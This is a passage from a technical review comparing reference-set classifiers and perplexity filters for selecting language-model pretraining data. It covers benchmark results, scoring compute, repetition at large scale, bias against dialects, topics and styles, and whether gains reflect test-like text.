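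The fastText classifier's advantage over no classifier is better supported. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, it was 2.7 points under one set of training settings and 4.4 under a better one, where CORE rose from 39.7 to 44.1. Li and colleagues also trained models on C4, RedPajama and DCLM-Baseline under five combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the three datasets ranked in the same order each time. But DCLM-Baseline led by at least three points in all five, so this check provides little evidence about whether a 1.2-point lead would hold across settings.

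### Other comparisons on one pool

Three other studies each applied both kinds of filter to a single pool and trained models on the text each filter selected. *ScalingFilter* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used 125 billion tokens from five Common Crawl snapshots. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* used a 6.3-billion-token sample of Dolma. *QuRating* (2024) used 260 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a heavily deduplicated mixture of web pages and curated sources. The table shows their results alongside those from DataComp-LM. Each study used its own tasks and scoring, so scores can be compared only within a row. DSIR is the method that estimates density ratios from counts of words and word pairs.

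| Study and model size | Share kept | No filter | Reference-set filters | Perplexity filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 1.4 billion | not stated | 27.5 | 30.2 (fastText) | 29.0 (low) |
| *ScalingFilter*, 1.3 billion | 70% | 48.2 | 50.7 (classifier), 50.5 (DSIR) | 50.2 (middle) |
| *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, 1.5 billion | 50% | 5.8 | 7.1 (fastText), 7.6 (DSIR) | 8.2 (middle) |
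| *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, 137 million | 50% | 5.0 | 5.4 (fastText), 5.6 (DSIR) | 5.3 (middle) |
| *QuRating*, 1.3 billion | 12% | 44.9 | 42.9 (DSIR, Wikipedia), 43.8 (DSIR, books) | 41.7 (low), 43.5 (high) |

The two kinds of filter performed almost equally in the *ScalingFilter* study. The classifier led perplexity by half a point of plain accuracy, even though the researchers gave it OpenWebText, the best of several reference sets. Each filter kept 70 percent of the documents, so any two selections must share at least 40 percent of the pool.

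The researchers' own method did slightly better than both, with 51.3. It scores a document by comparing its perplexity under a small and a large version of the same model:

$$d(x)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{small}}(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{large}}(x)}$$

The method keeps documents with a high ratio, where the larger model predicts the text much better than the smaller one. Gibberish gets a low ratio because neither model can predict it, and so does boilerplate, because both can. The researchers present the method as free of any reference set, but the two models were the 124-million- and 774-million-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, which were trained on WebText, a curated collection. When the researchers trained the pair on unfiltered Common Crawl instead, the average fell to 50.3, slightly below the ordinary classifier's. Training the pair on Wikipedia gave 51.1. Comparing two models'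 scores may help, but part of the gain still came from curated text.

The Dolma study reports the clearest advantage for the perplexity filter. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained on perplexity-filtered data scored 3.3 points higher than the fastText one on world knowledge and 5.8 higher on commonsense reasoning, but 4.0 lower on symbolic problems. However, these models were trained on only about 6 billion tokens, or four per parameter, and the usual rule is 20. The unfiltered model scored 0.44 on commonsense, which is barely above guessing and worse than the 1.81 of the unfiltered model with 137 million parameters. The models of that smaller size had about 44 tokens per parameter, and among them the perplexity filter did worse than both reference-set filters by a few tenths of a point. So this study mostly supports perplexity filtering for badly undertrained models.

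*QuRating* has the most discouraging results for both families, since every version did worse than a random sample. Its perplexity filters scored text with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and kept only the lowest or highest perplexity range, never the middle. Its reference sets were Wikipedia and books, and similar positive examples also hurt in the DataComp-LM test with a 10 percent cutoff. When developers have already cleaned and mixed a pool, a strict cutoff has little bad text left to remove, so it mainly makes the text less varied.

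Filtering the same pool by rating did help. QuRating rates pages with a model trained to imitate GPT-3.5's judgments. Selecting for "educational value" raised the average from 44.9 to 46.7, about as much as training on 50 percent more random text, which gave 46.8. Selecting pages from this pool could therefore improve the model, but Wikipedia, books and raw perplexity were poor guides for choosing them.

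Gao also reports that the Pile team found in 2020 that models trained on a perplexity-filtered dataset from Common Crawl did worse on certain tasks than models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl. This fits Gao's own classifier experiments, where filtering too hard towards one kind of text lowered accuracy. The Pile team's result doesn't show that perplexity filters are worse than classifiers, because the comparison didn't include a classifier.

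In these studies, reference-set filters produced better models than perplexity filters more often than the reverse. The gaps were usually about a point or less, and the larger ones did not all favor the same side. The choice of reference set or part of the perplexity range mattered at least as much as the kind of filter.

### Languages other than English

Perplexity filters have long been common in multilingual datasets, largely because of the pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues published, but the best multilingual comparison omits them. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared three reference-set filters on Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish pages in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. They trained a separate classifier for each language, with up to 80,000 positive examples from multilingual instructions, conversations and exam questions. They trained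 one-billion-parameter models on the filtered text and ranked the results on each benchmark.

One method was a fastText classifier. Another was a small neural network that used embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a model that covers 100 languages. The third measured how close a page's embedding was to the nearest positive example. With the largest reference set, the embedding classifier had the best average rank at 4.4 (lower is better), and fastText was second at 7.2. Unfiltered text ranked 8.7 and the nearest-example method 8.8. In the DataComp-LM test, fastText did better than the embedding classifier.

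This comparison is cleaner than the DataComp-LM one in one respect, because the classifiers had the same positive examples. It suggests that embeddings can help when the reference set is suitable, though the reversal may also come from different embeddings and a different kind of classifier. The positive examples included questions from MMLU, which was also a test in most of these languages, so the ranking may partly reflect how closely each filter's selections resemble the benchmark.

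The choice of positive examples mattered again. In a shorter experiment with the embedding classifier, using the full collection gave an average rank of 2.5, against 4.1 for unfiltered text. Using only the exam questions from one source gave 5.4, worse than no filter. Messmer and colleagues note that this source is small and that its German part is mostly driving-licence questions.

### What it takes to score a document

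FastText classifiers and KenLM models are fast enough that a developer can largely ignore the compute they use, but neural scoring models are not. The table converts four published figures to a common scale, assuming documents of 1,000 tokens.

| Scoring method | Hardware | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| fastText classifier (Wang and colleagues) | Machine with 80 processors | 0.24 milliseconds |
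| Neural classifier (Wang and colleagues) | High-end GPU | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Rating model (*QuRating*) | Nvidia H100 GPU | 7 milliseconds |
| Perplexity, 137-million-parameter model (*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*) | Nvidia RTX A5000 GPU | 32 milliseconds |

These times depend on the hardware as much as the method. The QuRating model is about ten times the size of the 137-million-parameter perplexity model but processed text faster because it ran on an H100, a far more powerful chip than the RTX A5000 used for the perplexity model. The perplexity time also excludes training the scoring model. On the same Dolma sample, the fastText filter took 3.6 hours in total and DSIR took four.

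A developer who wants perplexity from a neural network instead of KenLM pays much more, and the bill matters most for small models. Scoring a token takes about a third of the computation that training a model of the same size on it would take. If the scoring model has $N_s$ parameters, the final model has $N$, and the final model makes one pass over a fraction $f$ of the pool, then

$$\frac{\text{scoring compute}}{\text{training compute}}\approx\frac{N_s}{3fN}$$

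If a filter uses the 154-million-parameter scoring model from the DataComp-LM test and keeps 10 percent of the data, scoring would add about 37 percent to the compute for training a 1.4-billion-parameter model and about 7 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Developers can spread this compute over several models if they reuse the scores. The filter still has to improve the model enough to justify the extra compute, and in the DataComp-LM test fastText did better with a tiny fraction of the compute.

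### When a model needs more text

Most of these experiments trained small models from pools many times larger than they needed, so the researchers could discard a lot of text without running short. A large model can't be so choosy. If training uses $T$ tokens and the cleaned pool holds $P$, then the average number of passes over the kept text is

$$E=\frac{T}{fP}$$

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a pretraining run large enough for a strict filter to force heavy repetition. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 8.3 trillion came from English web pages. After deduplication and rule-based filtering, it had 14.9 trillion English web tokens to choose from. A 10 percent cutoff, the best setting in the DataComp-LM test, would have left 1.5 trillion and required between five and six passes over them. Ankner and colleagues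 found that repetition began to hurt performance after about four passes. Reflection kept 45 percent instead, and the English web text in the finished mixture repeats about 1.5 times on average.

*Programming Every Example* (2024) raises the same objection to FineWeb-Edu, which keeps about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The paper's own filter typically keeps 23 to 28 percent, which leaves up to three times as much unique text as FineWeb-Edu does. At Beam's scale, training on FineWeb-Edu alone would require repeating it more than six times.

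Reflection chose its cutoff by training models of increasing size. It divided the English web text into twenty tiers by classifier score, each with 5 percent of the tokens, and trained on the top few tiers, repeating the text to fill a fixed budget. The smallest model in the sweep did best on the top three tiers and the largest on the top six, which suggests that the best keep fraction grows with scale. This is unlikely to be just because larger models run out of text, since Reflection shrinks the pool for small models so that they repeat text about as often as the full-sized model would. The trend agrees with the finding by Mohri and colleagues that larger models benefit less from filtering. Beam was much larger than any model in the sweep, so Reflection guessed that it should use more tiers and kept nine.

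Reflection also measured how much a better classifier is worth. It fitted a curve of held-out loss against training compute for a baseline dataset. For any other dataset, it could then read off how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. The ratio of that figure to the compute actually used is the compute efficiency:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\frac{C_{\text{baseline}}(L)}{C}$$

With the same tiers and repetition schedule, text chosen by the older fastText classifier from DataComp-LM would have needed 35 percent more compute to reach the same loss as text chosen by Reflection's own classifier. Reflection treats differences under 5 percent as noise.

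This gain depends on using the whole ranking. Li and colleagues built the DataComp-LM classifier to pick out the top 10 percent of documents, whereas Reflection wanted to order documents from best to worst. On about 100 documents that a strong language model had ranked, the DataComp-LM classifier's order had a correlation of 0.02 with the model's order, against 0.88 for Reflection's classifier. Reflection's classifier had learned from another language model's judgments, so its close agreement with a model judge is unsurprising, but the training experiment also supports its ranking. That experiment measured held-out loss on general web text, not benchmark accuracy. Reflection compared only classifiers, so its test doesn't show how a perplexity filter would do at this scale.

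### Repeating the best text instead of cutting off the rest

A cutoff gives every document it keeps the same weight. Large developers have begun to repeat high-scoring text more often instead, which lets them favour it without discarding as much data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a fastText classifier whose positive examples are those of DataComp-LM plus two collections of chatbot conversations. Its developers first remove duplicates as thoroughly as they can, cutting the web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, so that any repetition in the final data is deliberate.

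The developers sort the remaining web pages into 24 topics and split each topic into twenty tiers by classifier score, which gives 480 groups. They drop the bottom 40 percent by quality and repeat the best text up to seven times. The pool held 8.14 trillion web tokens, and the final mixture uses 4.51 trillion. Only about a third of the pool's web documents appear in the mixture, but it has more than half as many tokens as the pool because it repeats documents and may also favour longer ones. The developers compare each page with others on the same topic, so they don't lose a whole topic just because its pages get low classifier scores.

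Reflection adopted this approach and compared sampling evenly from its nine tiers with several schedules that repeat better tiers more. The best schedule, which repeats the top text about twice and tapers off below it, was roughly 10 percent more compute-efficient than even sampling. This gain is modest and smaller than the gain from the better classifier, but it requires no extra text.

Small-scale results from *QuRating* support the same conclusion. The paper compared selecting only the highest-rated pages with random sampling that favoured those pages. Both methods averaged 46.7 when pages were rated for educational value, but random sampling scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher for the other three qualities. It also gave much better held-out perplexity, probably because it covered more of the pool.

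It is less clear how much repetition is useful. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that high-quality data lost its value faster than low-quality data with repeated training. Those experiments used models that match images with text, so the result may not apply to language models. Reflection's cap of about two repetitions is much lower than the seven in Olmo 3, and neither number comes from a test of how quickly the best web text loses its value.

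Strict filtering leaves too little text much sooner in languages with less text online. To leave about 70 billion training tokens, Messmer and colleagues had to keep 56 percent of their Arabic documents and 65 percent of their Danish ones, compared with 10 percent for Chinese, German and French. The gains over unfiltered text were smaller in Arabic and Danish. Turki and colleagues also ran short of Arabic text, and their strictest cutoffs did worse than a looser one.

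Perplexity filters have had less testing under these conditions. Ankner and colleagues found that a looser cutoff, which keeps more data, still helped on the Pile, but their gain on Dolma shrank with longer training. Neither Olmo 3's developers nor Reflection used perplexity to decide how often to repeat a document.

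## Whose writing and which subjects each filter removes

Many of the filters in the last section led to models that scored within about a point of each other, but the filters may have kept very different text. If two filters raise a benchmark average equally but discard different people's writing, a developer who looks only at accuracy won't notice the difference.

Researchers have documented in some detail the prejudices of those who choose reference sets, but they have seldom looked for similar prejudices in perplexity filters. Supporters of perplexity filters often argue that they avoid the prejudices found in reference sets, but this contrast is partly due to reference sets having been studied more for bias.

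### School newspapers under GPT-3's filter

Web pages rarely come with reliable information about their authors, which makes it hard to study whose writing a filter favours. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* by collecting 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high schools published in their newspapers between 2010 and 2019. They knew where each school was, so they could match its articles to public statistics about the school and its area.

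They then rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and an imitation of WebText as the good examples and Common Crawl as the contrast. Their classifier correctly identified the source of held-out text 91.7 percent of the time. They fitted a regression across 968 schools to estimate how the average score changes with each characteristic while the others stay fixed. The table gives the statistically significant results, in percentage points of the classifier's score.

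| Difference between two schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| Every local adult has a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Most of these effects are small for realistic differences between schools, but they add up. For example, a rural public school might have 250 students and be in a county where 15 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000. A city public school might have 1,000 students and be in an area where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000. If both have 16 students per teacher, the regression predicts average scores of about 0.22 for the rural school and 0.35 for the city school. Under OpenAI's random rule for GPT-3, an article scoring 0.22 had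 about a 0.6 percent chance of being kept, and one scoring 0.35 about a 1.1 percent chance. The filter would discard nearly everything from both schools, but it would be about twice as likely to keep the city article.

The regression explains only 14 percent of the variation between schools, so many rural schools will outscore urban ones. The sample also isn't representative, because it covers only schools that used one company's website template and kept their archives online.

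The classifier uses only word counts, not a school's location or its students' family income, so any social bias must come through the text. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found much larger effects from subject and form. Compared with pieces about food, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

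The researchers had no measure of quality for the newspaper articles, so they could not test directly whether better-funded schools publish better writing. They did compare the classifier with human judgments of other texts, and the results make it hard to argue that a higher score means better writing. Its scores did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction.

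### Two Wikipedia filters on the same websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) come closest to directly comparing reference-set and perplexity filters. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, and used those pages to identify each site's subject, its location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They ran ten filters on another page from each site. One was a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia, and another measured perplexity under a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia, so the two differed mainly in method.

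The researchers considered two cutoffs, one that keeps only the highest-scoring 10 percent of pages and one that removes only the lowest-scoring 10 percent. If a filter's scores were unrelated to subject, the first cutoff would keep about 10 percent of the pages on every topic, and the second would remove about 10 percent.

| | Classifier trained on Wikipedia | Perplexity under a Wikipedia model |
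|---|---|---|
| Topics most often in the top 10 percent | Research and universities (26%), film (25%), music (21%) | Law (24%), research and universities (20%), religion (19%) |
| Topics most often in the bottom 10 percent | Cleaning and other services (22%), homes (20%), insurance and care (16%) | Women's fashion (24%), online shops (23%), equipment (21%) |
| Occupations most often in the top 10 percent | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%), conductors (32%) | Law clerks (30%), litigators (26%), vice-chairs (25%) |
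| Occupations most often in the bottom 10 percent | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%), dental assistants (20%) | Jewellery designers (17%), lighting designers (16%), fashion designers (15%) |

The two filters ranked topics differently, with a correlation of only 0.38 across 50 topics. They were about equally biased by the crude measure of how far the extreme topics were from 10 percent. The perplexity filter had somewhat smaller extremes for occupations.

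The perplexity ranking of topics was much closer to that of a language-identification program, which estimates how likely a page is to be in English (correlation 0.86). Lucy and colleagues read pages with low English scores and found many lists of product names and specifications, from sites whose content had probably been mostly pictures. Perplexity under a Wikipedia model seems partly to measure whether a page contains ordinary English sentences. This fits the definition of perplexity, which is low for text that is easy to predict as well as for text that resembles the reference set.

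All of the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. They found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output. People in less prestigious occupations got lower scores from all five model-based quality filters, including perplexity, but the effect was small. In a regression for each filter, many topics had stronger effects than location or the type of owner, especially for the classifiers.

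The subjects a classifier preferred changed with its reference set. The classifier that imitates GPT-3's put 27 percent of news and media sites in its top 10 percent. One trained only on pages linked from Reddit put 32 percent of news and media sites and 43 percent of game developers' sites in its top 10 percent. The newer classifier from DataComp-LM seems to disfavor news, since it gave many news-like pages scores near zero. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* suggests that this classifier learned to treat news, or anything not written as questions and answers, as low quality. The school-newspaper findings therefore may not apply to current filters.

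### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compare African American Language with White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Many African Americans speak African American Language, which linguists describe as having its own consistent grammar. For example, a speaker might say "he running" where mainstream English requires "he is running".

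One study ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on 235,490 web documents that a statistical tool had identified as likely African American Language and an equal number it had identified as mainstream English. Thirteen filters were more likely to keep the mainstream documents. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers whose examples of good text included Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little African American Language. Such classifiers may respond mostly to subject, so a page about musicians could score well in any dialect, but the study didn't test this.

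One of the 16 was a perplexity filter that used a model trained on Wikipedia. Deas and colleagues count it with the rest in their discussion and don't compare it with the classifiers, so the total of 13 doesn't show which type of filter is worse for these writers.

There are also two reasons to doubt the total. The African American Language documents were about a third shorter on average, and many classifiers give short text lower scores regardless of dialect. The tool that identified the dialect was also unreliable on web text. Three annotators who speak African American Language read C4 documents that the tool had flagged, and found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23 percent of those it had given a probability above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. If the test documents were similar, some filters may have been rejecting keyword spam.

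The finished datasets show the same pattern as the filter test. According to the same tool, about 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb contain African American Language, compared with 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, the subset selected for educational value. The filter that produced this roughly thirtyfold drop is based on a large model's ratings, though keyword spam could account for part of the drop.

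Removing this text isn't always a loss. The annotators found the dialect's features in some C4 texts, and they thought 51 percent of those texts were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertising in which companies imitated the dialect. A filter that kept all of this text would give a model more African American Language, but much of it would be caricature.

### What a low-perplexity filter would do to a dialect

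The best evidence about perplexity and dialect comes from studies that measured perplexity without filtering any data. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher models, measured the models' perplexity on two sets of tweets, one associated with African Americans and the other with white Americans. Perplexity was higher on the African American set at every model size. Larger models had lower perplexity on both sets, but it fell at about the same rate, so the gap didn't close.

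The tweets came from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which combined tweet locations with census data on the people living there. The paper notes that not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American, so the labels apply to language more than to individuals. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which uses the same collection, reports that the tweets average only 19 tokens. Its example from the African American set spells "phone" as "fone", so part of the gap could come from informal spelling.

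The gap also appears between matched texts, so differences in subject are less likely to be its only cause. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) tested how well models predicted hidden parts of texts in African American Language and of aligned texts in mainstream English. The models generally had higher perplexity on African American Language. The gaps were largest for verb phrases, and some of the dialect's best-known grammatical features, such as leaving out "is", involve verbs.

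A filter that keeps low-perplexity documents would probably discard more African American Language than mainstream English. This is an inference, since none of these studies built such a filter. It also assumes that the scoring model has a similar gap, which is likely if it was trained on Wikipedia or ordinary web text.

The effect depends on which range of perplexity the developer keeps. Suppose that the logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both dialects, but the minority dialect's curve is shifted upward by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that the minority dialect is too rare to affect the cutoffs. The percentages are calculated from these invented assumptions.

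| Range kept | Share of mainstream documents kept | Share of minority-dialect documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10 percent | 10% | 4% |
| Lowest half | 50% | 31% |
| Middle half | 50% | 45% |
| Highest half | 50% | 69% |

With the same scoring model, a filter can discard the minority dialect or favour it, depending on which perplexity range it keeps. In their tests on the Pile, Ankner and colleagues got the best results by keeping the half with the highest perplexity. That setting would give the dialect a larger share of the training data, but it would also keep more garbled text.

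A strict cutoff also magnifies a modest difference. In the example, a minority-dialect document is about 60 percent as likely to survive as a mainstream one if the filter keeps the lowest half, and about 37 percent as likely if it keeps only the lowest 10 percent. A classifier with a strict cutoff would likewise magnify the small differences between school newspapers.

### Do English standards carry over to other languages?

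Most good classifiers of text quality are built for English, which creates a related problem for developers who filter text in other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* tests whether reusing one makes a model worse at regional and cultural knowledge. The researchers translated about five million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with English classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's. They then trained a small network to predict each score from an embedding of the original text. This network can score pages without translating them, but its standard of quality comes from English.

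They compared the adapted classifier with a native one from Turki and colleagues, which learned from examples in each language. They trained one-billion-parameter models in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese on each classifier's selections and tested them on INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge. The models averaged 36.0 percent with the adapted classifier and 35.3 with the native one. On CulturalBench, which tests cultural knowledge, eight-billion-parameter multilingual models scored 61.6 percent with the adapted classifier, 61.4 with the native one, and 59.3 with a version of the adapted classifier trained only on English text.

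The researchers conclude that adapting a classifier in this way doesn't add regional or cultural bias, provided the English classifier and the embedding model are unbiased. This doesn't address the main concern, which is that the English classifier may itself be biased. They call FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions culture-neutral, but the resulting ratings could still be biased.

The evidence from the larger models is also limited. The researchers gave a model already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens another 63 billion, so the filters chose less than 1 percent of its training text. Some country scores are based on very few questions. The two French scores, 64.3 and 57.1 percent, match 9 and 8 right answers out of 14.

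The paper's general results are a more useful check, because they include models trained on text that wasn't filtered with a quality classifier. On INCLUDE, filtering with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the average score from 28.2 to 29.1 percent at one billion parameters, from 30.1 to 30.8 at three billion, and from 38.0 to 38.2 at eight billion. These scores show no sign that filtering reduces a model's regional knowledge. But INCLUDE tests what a model knows about a region, and a model could do well on it while learning little about how people there write. The paper didn't test any perplexity filters, so its results don't show whether they would do better or worse.

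### Writing like an encyclopedia

A classifier can also penalise people for their style, even when the content is sound. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested this by having a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59.

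About 6 percent of the pages that originally scored 2 or below reached FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3 after rewriting. The paper's abstract gives 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, but its results section gives 6 percent, and slightly over 7 percent for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Either figure is large, since the classifier normally keeps only about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens.

The researchers sorted pages into 26 categories, such as science and books, and the average score rose after rewriting in every one. A good explanation in a chatty blog post could therefore score lower than an equally good one written in the style of an encyclopedia. The experiment may exaggerate this penalty, because a strong language model could also have removed clutter or made an explanation clearer. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting introduced errors and treat their figures as approximate.

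The paper attributes part of the problem to the model that rated the classifier's training examples, which gave higher ratings than human raters did. The classifier learned to reproduce those ratings, so it acquired a bias that doesn't appear in the instructions.

### Long documents, short documents

A classifier can also use length as a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues found that longer opinion pieces scored higher, and Lucy and colleagues found that longer web pages did too, with all their reference-set classifiers. But when Nait Saada and colleagues used the instructions and responses in OpenOrca as the reference set, their classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. A web page of a few sentences may look more like an instruction and its answer than a long article does.

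The software can add a length bias of its own. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) describes how fastText, the tool behind many of these classifiers, adds a marker to the end of every document and learns a weight for it as if it were a word. FastText averages its features, so the marker matters more in short documents. For a document with $n$ words, the classifier's log-odds are roughly

$$z(x)=\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j+a_{\text{end}}\right)$$

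where $a_j$ is the contribution of word $j$ and $a_{\text{end}}$ is that of the marker. Suppose the marker's contribution is −20. In a document of 19 words, it lowers the log-odds by 1, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.27. In a document of 999 words, it lowers them by only 0.02. If the marker's weight is positive, short documents gain instead. The researchers fixed this by setting the weight to zero.

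Perplexity has the advantage of averaging over tokens, so it has no built-in preference for longer pages. In tests by Lucy and colleagues, the Wikipedia perplexity filter was the only model-based quality filter that didn't favour them.

### The subjects that perplexity removes

Ankner and colleagues found that perplexity filtering can change the subject mix. When they kept the highest-perplexity half of the Pile, the shares of its two general web collections nearly doubled, while the shares of PubMed Central (medical papers), arXiv (scientific preprints) and GitHub (code) each fell by two-thirds or more.

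Because the filter kept exactly half of the text, these changes in share also show how much of each source survived. Nearly all of a source survived if its share nearly doubled, but only a sixth survived if its share fell to a third. The filter therefore discarded at least five-sixths of the medical papers, preprints and code, even though nobody had decided to train the model on less of them.

The filter kept the text that was hardest to predict, so most of this technical writing must have been relatively easy for the scoring model. That is plausible for code, which repeats the same names and formatting, and for papers full of standard phrases. Both may also have been easier to predict because the scoring model had trained on a random part of the Pile, which includes a lot of code and papers.

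On Dolma, Ankner and colleagues instead kept the middle half by perplexity. This still increased the share of general web text at the expense of code and scientific papers, though by less than on the Pile.

These shifts may explain why filtering the Pile lowered the three-billion-parameter model's score on symbolic problems from 4.88 to 2.91. The one-billion-parameter model's score fell much less, from 3.53 to 3.36. All of these scores are close to random guessing, so small changes are hard to interpret. Ankner and colleagues left the link between removed subjects and lost skills to future work.

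A reference-set filter might also have removed technical text, but Ankner and colleagues didn't test one. In the *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* experiments, fastText led perplexity by 4 points on symbolic problems, which suggests that perplexity filters may be particularly weak on technical text.

### Chosen bias and inherited bias

Other people can inspect a reference set, criticise it and propose a different one. In their critique of OpenWebText, the public imitation of the collection that OpenAI used, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of its web domains supplied 75 percent of its documents, and that the most common sites were large British and American news outlets. Reddit links determined what went into the collection, and they cite a 2016 survey in which 71 percent of Reddit users were men.

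A classifier can learn preferences that are not apparent from its list of sources. The people who chose OpenOrca didn't intend to favour short documents, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended to penalise the word "I". Researchers discovered these preferences only by testing the finished classifiers, and could then correct some of them, for example by removing the end marker's weight.

The bias of a perplexity filter comes from the scoring model's training data and the range of perplexity that the developer keeps. When the model is trained on Wikipedia, outsiders can inspect that data as easily as a classifier's reference set. If it is trained on the pool being filtered, nobody chose its standard of normal writing, so nobody has to defend it. Changing the range can turn a penalty into a preference, as in the dialect example, so knowing only that a developer used a perplexity filter doesn't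 tell an outsider whose writing it removes.

A filter that uses a large model's ratings is biased both by the definition the model is given and by how the model applies it. Anyone can read FineWeb-Edu's definition of an educational page and disagree with it, but the rating model's tendency to score pages too high can be found only by having people rate the same pages.

None of this evidence supports calling perplexity the more neutral method. In the one direct comparison, on the AboutMe websites, the two Wikipedia filters were biased to a similar degree but favoured different subjects. No published comparison clearly separates the two families for African American Language. The better argument for reference sets is that their biases are easier to find and debate, although a developer still has to look for them.

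### Does the bias reach the trained model?

Most of these studies show only that a filter gives some writing lower scores. Gururangan and colleagues, Lucy and colleagues, and Deas and colleagues didn't train language models on the text their filters kept, so their studies can't show whether a model trained on it would do worse for the people whose writing was removed, or by how much.

The gap between dialects stayed about the same as the Gopher models grew, so developers probably can't rely on scale to fix it. The researchers suggest that a dialect's scarcity in the training data can cause such a gap. But they compared models of different sizes and didn't vary the filter, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from filtering. African American Language may already have been scarce in the data before filtering.

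The studies that did train models on filtered text used tests that can't detect this harm. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores across 33 question-answering tasks, and the multilingual study tested regional and cultural knowledge. A model can answer questions about Brazil correctly and still misunderstand text written in a regional dialect.

A direct test would not be very difficult, since the tweets and the matched texts already exist. Researchers could train small models on the same pool with a classifier, a perplexity filter or no quality filter, then measure each model's loss on matched texts in two dialects. They would need to compare the gap between the dialects rather than the loss on one dialect, because filtering can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. They would also need to train several models of each kind, since the differences between filters are often no larger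 than the differences between repeated runs.

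## What gains on benchmarks do and do not show about the data

Developers who judge filters only by benchmark scores can miss harm to particular groups of writers. They also can't tell whether a filter raised a model's scores by selecting better text or by selecting text that looks like the tests.

### Better answers, worse predictions

The usual alternative to a benchmark is perplexity on held-out text. Filtering can worsen perplexity even as the model's answers improve. Ankner and colleagues saw this on both the Pile and Dolma, and recommend judging filters directly on benchmarks. But a developer who uses only benchmarks loses a check that doesn't depend on them. If the filter favours text that resembles the tests, scores will rise and the developer won't see what the model lost.

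Human judgment could be another check on data quality. Li and colleagues had 16 AI students and professors mark 499 web pages as good or bad training text, then compared the marks with each filter's ranking. AskLLM, a filter that uses a chat model, agreed with them most. It ranked a page they marked good above one they marked bad about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for the fastText classifiers. Yet the AskLLM filter led to a CORE score of about 28.5, while several fastText classifiers led to scores above 31. The text people prefer evidently differs from the text that raises benchmark scores, but this experiment can't show which is the better guide to quality. The raters also weren't fully independent of the benchmarks, because their instructions encouraged them to look at the evaluation tasks first.

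### Text that resembles exam questions

Nait Saada and colleagues compared selected text with the benchmarks directly by plotting embeddings of web pages and benchmark questions in two dimensions. With several reference sets, a stricter cutoff moved the selected text towards the benchmark questions. A two-dimensional plot loses most of the information in an embedding, but a second measurement supports the same result. When they divided the KnowledgePile reference set into ten parts by classifier score, the distance between each part's average embedding and that of ARC-Easy tracked performance on ARC-Easy.

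The DataComp-LM classifier favours questions and answers. It uses fastText, which relies on individual words, so researchers can work out how much each word adds to a page's score. *Predictive Data Selection* lists the words that raise the score most, including "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "ELI5". Words typical of blogs and comment sections, such as "Posted" and "Comments", lower it. The websites that supplied the most selected text included Physics Forums, the mathematics section of Stack Exchange, and Quizlet, a site for study flashcards.

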